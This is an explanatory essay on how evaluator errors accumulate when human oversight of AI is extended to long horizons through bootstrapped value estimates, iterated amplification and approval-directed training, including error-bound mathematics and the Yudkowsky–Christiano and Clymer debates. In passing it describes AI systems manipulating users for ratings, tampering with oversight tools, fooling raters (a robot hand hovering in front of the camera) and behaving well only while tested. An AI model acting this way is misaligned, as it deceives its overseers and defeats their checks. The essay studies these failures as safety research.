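# How evaluator errors compound when human oversight is extended to longer horizons step by step

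## How short-horizon human judgment is extended step by step

Humans often oversee an AI system by training it. A person rates the system's answers, compares two pieces of its work or shows it how to do a task, and training shifts the system toward what the person preferred. The *evaluator* is the source of this feedback, either the person or a model that has learned to predict the person's verdicts. This training is limited by how well the evaluator can tell good work from bad. People can often do this for a page of text or a week of work, but often not for a year of work.

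Several proposals extend human judgment across this gap in steps. A model learns the person's verdicts over a short stretch, and its predictions then help produce the verdicts for a longer stretch, which train the next model. The *horizon* of a judgment is how far ahead it counts the consequences of an action. In the simplest version, each step makes the horizon a little longer. Nobody has to judge the whole year directly, but each step inherits the mistakes of the steps before it and may add new ones.

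### The trouble with grading at the end

One difficulty with the obvious alternative, letting the system work for a year and training it on the result, is delay. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider the choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model could in principle learn to predict the long-term health of transit systems from past outcomes, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. For the same reason, paulfchristiano (2019) argues in *Capability amplification* that consequences over years or decades are of little use for defining a machine learning problem in practice, even if they would be adequate for a philosophical definition.

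Late outcomes are also scarce. An organization's annual result provides only one grade a year for thousands of separate decisions. Machine learning tends to need far more data. Even on toy algorithmic problems, Christiano and colleagues' comparison models needed tens of millions of labeled examples to learn.

A person may also be unable to grade the year at all. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) notes that the volume and complexity of an agent's work can exceed what users can follow. Its example of a consequential choice in such work is an agent that drops incomplete records while analyzing data, and so changes which population the results describe. Handing the grading to another AI system does not yet solve the problem. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested eleven judge models on long computer-use tasks and found that they still struggled to spot subtle failures in runs that otherwise looked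 complete. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that longer tasks also give an agent more chances to tamper with the tools of oversight and lead it into situations that people know less well.

Neither of the two remaining shortcuts works well. One is to have a person review every action before it happens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, observes that long unattended runs rule this out by definition. The other is to train on a short-term stand-in for the long-term goal, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system that maximizes reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

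### Rewards, values and the Bellman backup

The theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, gives a precise way to build long-horizon judgments out of short ones. At each step the system is in a *situation* (called a "state" in the technical literature) and chooses an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores only that step, and moves to a new situation, which may depend partly on chance. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation. A *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a situation. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next step counts relative to the present one. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters.

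Suppose someone has an estimate Vₙ of the best total reward obtainable over n steps. An estimate for n + 1 steps follows from it:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · E Vₙ(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, a is an action, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and E is the average over the situations that might come next. For each available action, the formula adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the situations that might follow, then takes the highest sum. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) uses the standard name for this computation, a *Bellman backup*, after Richard Bellman. Repeating it is called *value iteration*. If V₀ is zero everywhere, V₁ covers one step, V₂ covers two, and so on. If γ is below 1, the estimates converge to the true long-run value function, V*, which a further backup leaves unchanged.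 *Practical Linear Value-approximation Techniques for First-order MDPs* (2012) writes this property as an equation with V* on both sides.

*Bootstrapping* is the general term for using a learned estimate of later value as the target for learning an earlier or longer-horizon estimate. It avoids having to wait n + 1 steps to see what happens.

### A clinic's year, one week at a time

Take a clinic in which an AI system schedules the maintenance of equipment. The manager can judge one week reliably. On Friday the manager looks at what broke, which appointments the clinic had to cancel and what the contractors charged, and gives the week a score between 0 and 1. The aim is a good year of 52 weeks. Every week counts the same, so γ = 1 and a perfect year is worth 52. (A clinic that planned for an unlimited future would need γ below 1 to keep the total finite. At γ = 0.98, perfect weeks forever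 add up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so the two set-ups are of similar size.)

Now suppose a sterilizer is due for service. Servicing it closes a treatment room for a day, and the week scores 0.8. Skipping the service keeps the room open, and the week scores 0.9 but ends with a worn machine.

In the first round, the manager scores many single weeks, and a model, V₁, learns to predict from the situation on Monday morning what the best schedule for that week would score. V₁ predicts 0.9 for a clinic with a freshly serviced sterilizer and 0.6 for one with a worn sterilizer, because faults will lead to lost appointments.

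In the second round, the manager still judges only one week at a time, but the training target is now the manager's score plus V₁ for the situation at the end of that week. A second model, V₂, learns the highest of these two-week totals for each situation, on a scale from 0 to 2. For the serviced machine, V₂ is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. For the worn machine, the best plan is a late and more disruptive service, which scores 0.5 and is followed by a week that scores 0.9, so V₂ is 1.4.

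In the third round the target is one week's score plus V₂, and a third model learns three-week totals, which go into the targets of round four. The verdict on the sterilizer changes along the way:

| Horizon | Skip the service | Service now |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Two weeks | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 |
| Three weeks | 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3 | 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 |

The manager never had to say that skipping maintenance is shortsighted, because that conclusion came from backing up judgments of single weeks. But the manager's share of the target shrinks quickly. By round 52 the target can be as high as 52, with at most 1 coming from the manager's score and the rest from the previous model.

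In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) calls a sum of this form a *bootstrapped return*, meaning the rewards over a period plus the estimated value of the state at its end. The chain extends the time horizon, and its steps can be longer than a week. Under one proposal, a simulation of a person working for three months would create a simulation of six months' work, and so on up to decades. The same structure suits prediction. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short-term forecasts, each serving as the target for the one before.

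### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a model to answer progressively harder questions. Christiano and colleagues start with a human expert, H, and a model, X, that at first answers at random. In the *amplification* step of each cycle, H breaks a question into subquestions, passes each to a copy of X, and combines the replies into an answer. In the *distillation* step, X learns through supervised training to give that answer directly. H then uses the improved X in the next cycle.

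Early on, X's answers to subquestions are useless and H ignores them, so X learns to answer only the questions that H can answer alone. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X can handle, and X learns to answer those too. Because H's time is limited, another model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and H′ generates the training data for X. If everything goes well, the final X approximates the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of H would give.

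An example from paulfchristiano illustrates the amplification step. A system cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but it can answer three other questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). A person who asks those three questions can work out that sugar is more soluble by a factor of about six. The amplified system can be far slower than the original, as long as it is better, meaning that we would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise.

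The procedure assumes that people can do two things, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with the defense of a computer network. They must be able to split the task into clear parts, such as considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They must also be able to do the smallest tasks themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

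The clinic's manager could use the same method on the question "Is this a good maintenance plan for the year?" Copies of the model would estimate which machines are likely to fail, what each closure would cost and whether the contractors' visits clash, and the manager would weigh the answers. The method extends the horizon here only because a question about the year happens to split into questions about shorter periods. It could also be used in the same way on a hard question about a single afternoon.

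Christiano and colleagues describe expert iteration, a close relative of their method used to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero, as closely analogous to the Bellman update. They stress that Go differs in having an external objective, since the rules determine who won regardless of the program's intermediate estimates. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines replies, including the value judgments H makes in doing so. The clinic's chain is somewhere between these cases, because the manager provides new weekly scores in every round but there is never an annual result to check the total against.

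### Approval-directed bootstrapping

A third route extends the overseer's ability. An approval-directed agent estimates how its overseer would rate each available action after careful thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The evaluator gives this rating, called *approval*, when the agent acts, and takes into account the effects expected later. On Monday, the clinic's manager would rate "service the sterilizer on Tuesday" based on how the service should help over the coming months.

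An agent like this does only what looks good to its overseer, so it will be weak if the overseer is. Bootstrapping is a proposed solution in which the overseer may consult the current agent while rating an action, for example to look up the sterilizer's fault history or estimate the cost of a breakdown. Overseer and agent together judge slightly better than the agent could alone, so their ratings can train a slightly better agent, which then helps with the next ratings. The overseer personally rates only a sample of actions, and a model of the overseer's judgment rates the rest.

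Farquhar and colleagues give a current mathematical formulation of approval. The agent maximizes r^I + r^A for the present step alone, where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. They require that r^A not depend on observing the action's results. Foresight about the remaining 51 weeks therefore has to come from the overseer, using any available help, whereas in the clinic's chain of backups it comes from the previous model.

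### Where errors enter

All three procedures can go wrong at the same three points.

The first is the person's own misjudgment. A common form is confusing a means with an end. Van Roy describes an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, and a reward function fitted to their choices rewarded climbing the ladder. The trained policy climbed to the top and stayed there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment. The clinic manager can make the same mistake. If the manager lowers a week's score because it ended with a worn sterilizer, the score already includes some of next week's trouble, which V₁ then subtracts again.

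The second source of error is that the model copies its target imperfectly. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was in turn slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because each correct answer required several correct subanswers.

The third source of error is that new kinds of situation appear as the horizon grows. A plan that never closes a treatment room may, by week 30, leave the equipment in a condition that did not occur in any week the manager scored. Even if the manager and the model made no errors in familiar situations, V would still be a guess in this one. Iterated amplification has a similar problem, because the training questions must cover the subquestions that come up along the way as well as the questions of real interest.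 Scoring ordinary weeks more carefully does not reduce this error, so someone has to judge the unfamiliar cases.

Errors from any of these sources may be random or systematic. A *random error* varies independently from one judgment to the next. If the manager's scores scatter around the right figure with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 scores for the same kind of week has a standard deviation of 0.01. A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction in every case of the same kind. If the manager always scores weeks without closures 0.05 too high, the average of 10,000 such scores will still be 0.05 too high.

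Training can turn the first kind of error into the second. Suppose V₁ was trained on only three noisy scores for weeks with a worn sterilizer, and it gives 0.7 where 0.6 is right. The noise is now part of the model, and every target that draws on V₁ for a worn sterilizer contains the same extra 0.1. The *per-round error*, ε, is the largest new error that one round of extension introduces in any situation, whatever its source. Here, ε for the first round is at least 0.1, even if V₁ is exactly right about every other machine in the clinic.

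## What approximate value iteration says about accumulating error

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem without a human evaluator. When there are too many situations to list, a learned model replaces the table of values, and the model is always slightly wrong. *Approximate value iteration* is value iteration with such a model. The mathematics is the same whether the error in a round comes from a poorly fitted neural network or a manager who misjudges a week, so the results apply to the clinic's chain, given a figure for ε.

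### How errors add up in the estimates

Write T for the Bellman backup, so that T V is the estimate that an exact backup of V would produce. One round of the chain is then

Vₖ₊₁ = T Vₖ + eₖ

where eₖ is the new error of that round, at most ε in size in every situation. Write ‖V − W‖ for the largest gap between two value functions in any situation.

The argument rests on one property of T. Suppose V and W differ by at most d everywhere. A backup adds the same immediate reward to both and multiplies the value of what follows by γ, so the totals for any given action differ by at most γd. The highest total under V then cannot differ from the highest total under W by more than γd either. A backup therefore shrinks any gap between two estimates at least by the factor γ. Since T leaves V* unchanged,

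‖V* − Vₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖T V* − T Vₖ‖ + ε ≤ γ‖V* − Vₖ‖ + ε

Each round keeps at most a fraction γ of the error it inherits and adds at most ε. Over k rounds this becomes

‖V* − Vₖ‖ ≤ ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏ‖V* − V₀‖

The last term is the error of the starting guess, which shrinks toward zero with more iterations. The sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so in the long run the value error is at most ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, that bound is 0.5, on a scale where the maximum possible value is 50.

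### How wrong estimates turn into wrong decisions

The importance of a 1% error in the estimates depends on how the clinic fares when it acts on them. The *greedy policy* for V picks, in each situation, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted V. Its *loss* is the gap between V* and what the policy earns. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) showed that if V is within δ of V* everywhere, the loss is at most 2γδ/(1−γ).

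To see why, suppose a is the best action but the greedy policy picks b. V may be too low by δ for what follows a and too high by δ for what follows b. After discounting, b can look as good as a while being worse by 2γδ. The policy uses the same V at the next decision and can lose as much again. If L is the largest loss from any situation, then L ≤ 2γδ + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which a 1% value error can lead to a loss of up to 198% in policy value, which is the bound for γ = 0.99, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite".

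Putting ε/(1−γ) in place of δ gives the standard result for approximate value iteration after many rounds:

loss ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)²

Munos (2007) proves the bound this way in a few lines in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from errors accumulating in the value function over many rounds. The other comes from the policy acting on the same faulty value function week after week. At γ = 0.98 each factor is 50, and with ε = 0.01 the bound allows a loss of 49 out of a possible total reward of about 50. A policy that earns almost nothing would satisfy it, so the bound is no use as a guarantee.

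Singh and Yee also cover the case in which the immediate rewards are wrong by up to α. The loss is then at most (2γδ + 2α)/(1−γ). This is the normal case with a human evaluator, because the rewards are the person's own scores. If the manager misjudges single weeks by 0.01, that adds 1 to the bound, in addition to the effect of any error the same misjudgments cause in V.

### A year with a policy for every week

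The formulas above divide by zero for the clinic's 52-week year, where γ = 1. A direct argument gives a much better bound, as long as the clinic keeps the model from every round.

With n weeks left, the clinic follows πₙ, the greedy policy for Vₙ₋₁, which estimates the total score over the n − 1 weeks after the current one. The clinic uses V₅₁ in the first week of the year and V₅₀ in the second, and in the last week only that week's score matters. It uses each of the 52 policies once. Vₙ* is the best possible total over n weeks, and Wₙ is the total that the stored policies πₙ, πₙ₋₁, …, π₁ actually earn.

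V₀ is exact, and each round carries over all the error from the round before and adds at most ε, so Vₙ is within nε of Vₙ*.

Vₙ is also within nε of Wₙ. Apart from its new error, Vₙ is the score for the action that πₙ picks plus Vₙ₋₁ for the weeks that follow. Wₙ, the value of following the stored policies, is the score for that same action plus Wₙ₋₁, so the gap grows by at most ε per round.

Now consider the first decision of a period of H weeks. The best plan can look worse than it is by (H−1)ε, and the plan that the clinic will actually follow can look better than it is by (H−1)ε. Hence

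loss ≤ 2(H−1)ε

For 52 weeks and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.02 out of 52, or about 2%. Only 51 rounds add to the bound, because the choice in the last week doesn't rely on a model of later weeks. If the error is in the manager's scores, the last week adds to it too, and the bound is 1.04.

Most of the improvement comes from the comparison with Wₙ. If we knew only that the estimates were close to the best possible totals, we would have to allow for a loss of 2(n−1)ε on the decision with n weeks left. Over the year, these losses would add up to 26.5, about half of everything the clinic could earn.

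The bound of 1.02 is the best possible. Suppose the clinic chooses between two maintenance contractors at the start of the year and then has to keep the one it picks. The first contractor would be better by 1.02 over the remaining 51 weeks. But in each round, the model's new error makes the score 0.01 too low for weeks with the first contractor and 0.01 too high for weeks with the second. An error this small is hard to notice in a weekly score, but because it has the same direction every round, the two contractors look equally good after 51 rounds, and the clinic may choose the worse one.

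### Why one policy does so much worse than 52

The two clinics have the same per-round error and are about the same size, yet their bounds are 1.02 and 49. The usual form of value iteration discards the policies from earlier rounds and follows the last one indefinitely. The last round's estimate is close to what the clinic would earn by following the stored policies in order, but it can be far from what the clinic earns by repeating only the newest.

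Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, applied this to problems without an end. They keep the last m policies, use the newest first, then the one before it and so on back to the oldest, and then start again with the newest. After many rounds,

loss ≤ 2γε / [(1−γ)(1−γᵐ)]

With m = 1 this is the standard bound. As m grows, γᵐ shrinks towards zero and almost a whole factor 1/(1−γ) disappears. For γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01 the figures are:

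| Policies in the cycle | Bound on the loss, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 24.7 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| 52 | 1.5 |
| All of them, after very many rounds | 0.98 |

The training is the same in every row. Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, calculate that about 1/(1−γ) policies, here 50, are enough to come within a factor of 1.6 of the last row. They also point to a simpler method, cutting the endless problem off after some number of weeks and solving it as a finite one. At γ = 0.98, this method needs about 230 weekly policies to bring the value of the ignored future below 0.5.

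Scherrer and Lesner's worst case, taken from a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, shows the mechanism. In the clinic's terms, there is an overdue job. Doing it loses nothing, while putting it off lowers the week's score by 0.98 and leaves the clinic in the same situation. Every round has errors of size ε in just the wrong places, until putting the job off looks as good as doing it in one particular situation. The last policy may then put it off. A week later the clinic is in the same situation with the same policy, so it puts the job off again and keeps losing 0.98 a week forever, for a discounted total of 49. The policy from the round before makes its mistake in a different situation. If the clinic follows that policy in the second week, it does the job and loses 0.98 only once.

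This example proves that the standard bound for a single policy is the best possible for this algorithm. Lesner and Scherrer proved the same of the bound for cycles of every length. Both results describe the worst case for errors of size ε, in which the errors fall in exactly the right places and the tie breaks the wrong way. Scherrer and Lesner remark that most people consider the standard bound conservative in practice.

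The cycling trick has not been widely adopted. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the complexity of the result, since γ = 0.99 requires about 100 policies. This is hardly an obstacle for a clinic with 52 small models, but it might be for a large language model.

A single policy can also do well if the estimates converge. Munos shows that when the rounds converge on one value function V, the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the remaining gap between V and T V. With a gap of 0.01, the loss is at most 1 out of 50, about as good as the full cycle. Convergence is not guaranteed, but it is easy to check. Xie and Jiang drop the rounds altogether and look directly for a value function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation. They prove a loss bound that grows with one factor of 1/(1−γ) for an ordinary single policy. The clinic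 could do this, since the manager's weekly scores do not depend on the earlier models. It is less clear how to do it in iterated amplification, where the person needs the current model's help to produce the next round of answers.

The bounds with ε count every error at full size, even though some errors cancel. Scherrer (2012) notes in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that adding the same amount to the estimated value of every situation changes no decision.

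### Small losses and irreversible harm

A guaranteed loss of no more than 2% can still allow a serious failure. A perfect week is worth 1, so a bound of 1.02 allows a year with 51 perfect weeks and one that scores zero. If that zero stands for a patient infected by a badly sterilized instrument, 2% is the wrong way to measure what happened, because the scale counts no week's loss as more than 1, even when the harm can't be undone.

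Singh and Yee gave a similar warning. If a task's only aim is to reach a goal worth 1 that is 100 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 the goal is worth about 0.00003 at the start. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore has a loss of only about 0.00003, even though it fails the task completely. They advise choosing the rewards and the discount factor with care.

For the clinic, one could count an infection as a loss of 50 points. This would give infections serious weight in the decisions, but it would also make the errors larger. Misjudging the chance of an infection by one percentage point is now an error of 0.5 instead of 0.01, and 2(H−1)ε comes to 51. The guarantee is useless again, this time because the evaluator must be accurate about rare disasters, which people seldom get to practice judging.

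### When early errors fade

Older errors get less weight in the value error because each later round multiplies them by γ. An error from m rounds before the latest one has a weight of at most γᵐ. At γ = 0.98, that limit is about 36% for an error from 50 rounds back and 2% for one from 200 rounds back.

Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, extended this to the loss of the final policy. Errors in later rounds matter more, and the effect of early errors decays exponentially. They conclude that it is better to use more data, or a more powerful model, in the later rounds. To illustrate this, they ran value iteration on a chain of 100 situations with two actions, drawing fresh samples every 20 rounds. One schedule drew the same number of samples each time and the other drew an increasing number, with almost the same total. The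 increasing schedule produced clearly smaller errors.

When γ is below 1, this helps extended oversight because an evaluator could start out inaccurate and improve. In the clinic's year, however, γ and all its powers are 1, so early errors don't shrink. The first model, V₁, valued a week with a worn sterilizer at 0.7 instead of the correct 0.6. In the 52-week estimate, V₁ supplies the value of the last week of the year, so any plan that reaches that week with a worn sterilizer gets the full extra 0.1, as it did in round two. With γ = 0.98, the extra would have shrunk to 0.036.

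*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) states as a lemma that if D bootstraps follow one another and each adds at most ε error, the value error is at most Dε. Every bootstrap has the same weight in this bound, regardless of its position. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that one-step bootstrapping also accumulates large errors in practice when the discount factor γ is 1.

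So the advice to save effort for the later rounds does not apply to the clinic's year, where a more careful first round is worth as much as a more careful last one. Lowering γ would reduce the effect of early errors, but only by giving the distant future less weight. At γ = 0.9, week 52 has less than half a percent of the weight of week 1, which defeats the purpose of extending oversight to a full year.

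An error can persist in full without doing any damage. With the faulty V₁, skipping the service looks worth 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 over two weeks, and servicing still looks worth 1.7. Servicing the sterilizer is still correctly judged the better choice, so the error causes no loss. V₁ would have to be wrong by more than 0.2 to change the decision.

### Average error instead of worst-case error

So far ε has been the largest error in any situation. If the model is wrong by 0.5 in a single situation, ε is at least 0.5, even if the clinic rarely encounters that situation. Ordinary training does not control ε, because it reduces the average error over the training examples and can leave a few large errors.

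Munos proved bounds in terms of the average error. In the simplest version,

loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × C × (average error in a round)

The coefficient C measures how far the system can stray from the training data. It is the largest ratio between the probability that an action leads to a situation and that situation's share of the training examples.

Suppose the clinic's model is wrong by 0.5 whenever the sterilizer is worn and right otherwise. If the sterilizer was worn in 1% of the training weeks, the average training error is only 0.005. But if the trained policy skips services, so that the sterilizer is worn in 40% of weeks, the average error in use is 0.2, which is 40 times as high. If the sterilizer was never worn in training, the ratio is infinite, and a low training error puts no limit on the error in use. The Bellman backup can make this worse. It picks the action with the highest estimate,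 even if that estimate is high only by mistake, so it can steer the clinic towards situations that the model overrates.

When the condition holds, the gain can be large. Munos gives the example of a chain of N situations with a reward at each end and none in between, where the model can only fit a straight line to the values. The fit that minimizes the worst error is wrong by 0.5 at some point, however long the chain is, while the fit that minimizes the average error is wrong by only 2/N on average. Munos uses a more refined coefficient, which does not depend on N in this example, to show that the bound on the average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the worst-case bound does not shrink.

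Farahmand and colleagues weakened the condition by replacing the largest ratio with the ratio's root mean square over the training data. A severe mismatch then matters less if it concerns only a tiny part of the data. In a chain of 1,000 situations where the policy drifts towards one end, the largest ratio approaches 1,000, while the root mean square approaches about 32.

Some condition of this sort is necessary. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound showing that guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require the shift between training situations and later ones to be mild. A human evaluator's good record on ordinary weeks is therefore evidence about a year-long policy only to the extent that the policy keeps the clinic in similar weeks.

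### Fewer rounds, longer steps

If every round adds error, taking fewer rounds should reduce the total. A manager who judged four weeks at a time would need 13 rounds for the year instead of 52. With ε still at 0.01, the bound would fall from 1.02 to 2 × 12 × 0.01 = 0.24. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the discounted version, in which steps of length h reduce the factor for accumulated error from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γʰ). The new factor is up to h times smaller when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.98 and h = 4, it drops from 50 to about 13.

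But ε is unlikely to stay at 0.01, because four weeks are harder to judge than one. If the error grows in proportion to the length of the step, to 0.04, the bound for the year is 0.96, almost unchanged. Longer steps lower the bound only if the evaluator's error grows more slowly than the length of the step.

A learner that works from records of past behavior pays in another way. Its target for n steps adds up the rewards that followed n recorded actions, and whoever took those actions may have acted worse than the new policy would. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) derives an approximate law for the squared value error at horizon H:

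squared error ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

L is the average squared mismatch between the model and its n-step target, and A measures how much worse the recorded actions are, on average, than the policy's own. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises from zero at n = 1 towards H²A². The best n therefore depends on how good the recorded actions were.

The same formula shows that the value error can be large even when the training error is low. With one-step targets, H = 52 and a typical mismatch of 0.01, the value error is about 0.07, or seven times the training error, if the mismatches vary independently. If they all have the same sign, the value error is 0.52.

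Another option is to simulate several steps ahead with a learned model of the environment and use the value function only at the end. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound in which an H-step lookahead multiplies the value error by 2γᴴ/(1−γᴴ). At γ = 0.98, looking ten steps ahead reduces the multiplier from 98 to about 9. But the bound also includes errors in the learned model and any failure to find the best plan in the simulation. For the clinic, someone would have to predict how machines wear over ten weeks, and the manager's scores don't include that prediction.

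The most drastic way to cut the number of rounds is to double the horizon each time, as in the proposal to build six months of simulated work out of three. *Transitive RL* (2025) does this for goal-reaching tasks. It learns the value of a long route by joining two shorter ones of equal length, so the number of successive bootstraps grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. For example, six doublings extend a one-week horizon to 64 weeks.

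Fewer rounds do not necessarily mean less error. When values add up as they do in the clinic, a joined estimate contains the errors of both halves plus the error of joining them. If Eₙ is the error for n weeks, then E₂ₙ ≤ 2Eₙ + ε. With E₁ = ε, the bound is 3ε for 2 weeks, 7ε for 4, 15ε for 8 and 127ε for 64. Extending the horizon one week at a time, with the same ε in each round, gives a bound of 64ε for 64 weeks.

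## The view that small human errors will be magnified

Random errors would rarely bring the clinic near the worst-case bounds for approximate value iteration. People who expect extended oversight to fail think the errors won't be random, because training searches for the evaluator's mistakes and each round builds on the ones already found.

### Imperfect copies of imperfect copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list of objections to iterated amplification in 2018. Paul Christiano, who had proposed the method, replied to them in the same post.

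One objection, from Yudkowsky, concerns the amplification step. If thousands of good people each carry out one small step of a computer program, and nobody sees what the program as a whole does, their goodness cannot affect the result, because none of them would recognize a harmful plan. In an amplified system, each copy of the human expert H works briefly on a small piece of a question, so Yudkowsky saw no reason why the copies' good intentions should carry over to the whole system.

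Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but said the argument for amplification never assumed that they do. On Christiano's account, a system becomes harmful when some optimization process inside it pushes toward a harmful goal. The plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that increases their ability without introducing one, and repeat. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

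Yudkowsky's next objection is that distillation produces inexact copies. He liked the proposal because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy, but real copies are inexact, and the later ones imitate groups of earlier inexact copies. How much this matters depends on how the copies differ from the person. A copy that thinks just like Christiano but is five IQ points less clever is probably still safe. But if all we know is that people can't tell a copy from a person, the copy could differ in any way that people fail to notice. Yudkowsky compared this to checking a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to test that the program solves the cube, but hard to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals.

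An accuracy figure cannot settle whether small errors will be magnified, because it doesn't show which cases the errors affect. A copy that agrees with the clinic's manager about 99% of schedules might be wrong about a random 1%, or about exactly the schedules that leave instruments unsterilized.

Christiano accepted that perfect imitation is implausible but said that the proposal does not need it. Imperfect copies would make many mistakes, and the aim is for these mistakes to make the system less capable without making it dangerous. He agreed that imitation alone would not ensure this, so the proposal also needs two other techniques: a smarter overseer with insight into how the agent reaches its answers, and a way to find the situations in which the agent would behave worst. He considered both hard, and said that proof that either was impossible would largely persuade him that the approach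 was doomed.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that amplification has no outside standard like the rules of Go. Without such a standard, a Go-playing network might still choose somewhat better moves the longer it runs, up to a limit. One could train a second network to reproduce what the first does after 100 steps, run the second for longer, and repeat. Past the limit, nothing in this procedure would show whether the play was getting better or worse. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

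Yudkowsky later added an argument about the person's misjudgments. Human raters make regular errors that can be described briefly, and a model can learn any such regularity. A model that predicts ratings becomes more accurate if it learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgment. A system that then searches for the highest predicted rating will find the cases in which the rater would be fooled. This happened in a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

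### Three months, then six, then twelve

The dispute came up again in the comments on Clymer (2025), *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a post about handing AI safety research over to AI systems. Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good arguments about AI alignment from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. He gave the example of a foundation that runs essay contests to find out whether its view of AI timelines is groundless, but whose judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them. A model trained on the judges' verdicts would learn to be reassuring. Yudkowsky called this "GIGO", short for "garbage in, garbage out".

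Clymer replied by proposing a chain of simulations. An AI system first simulates an expert, in this case Yudkowsky, working for 3 months. Many copies of this simulation together produce what the expert would produce in 6 months, and they check that a new 6-month simulation is as competent as the real expert would be. The 6-month simulation then creates a 12-month one, and so on up to decades. Starting from 3 months, seven doublings would be enough to reach 32 years.

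The defense of the chain is that each simulation only has to judge a successor that works on slightly longer tasks than its own, so a sudden change in behavior is unlikely unless the successor behaves well only while its predecessor is testing it. Clymer granted that errors might compound if nobody looked out for them, but he thought faithful simulations would. He also thought the people at the start could have good reason to trust the last simulation in the chain, even though they could not force it to behave well.

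Yudkowsky doubted the first step, because a model that could simulate him would already be a mind capable of reflecting on itself, and dangerous for that reason. Another commenter objected that many copies working for 3 months cannot in general replace one person working for 6 months, because some computations have to happen in sequence and each copy can pass little information to the next. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best and said it was meant to illustrate how safety could survive several handovers.

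Small steps partly address Yudkowsky's question. They limit the new error in each round, because the successor's work resembles work familiar to the predecessor. But they don't correct an error that was there from the start. If the 3-month simulation overrates reassuring arguments, it will approve a 6-month simulation that overrates them too, and the check will find no problem because the two agree.

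Clymer addressed this in a follow-up post, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Graders would reward agents for how they reach their conclusions, such as how they respond to new evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. The graders would practice on questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. Some bias would remain, but the agents would only need to reach better conclusions than people would without them.

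Under this plan, the judges of the essay contest would no longer need to know when advanced AI will arrive, but they would still need to recognize good reasoning about it. Clymer adds that the plan only works if the agents are making an honest effort at the task, not already working out how to get the highest possible score.

### How choosing the best option turns noise into bias

In the essay contest, the evaluator is biased from the start. A chain of backups can also create bias from errors that average zero, because each round selects the option with the highest estimate.

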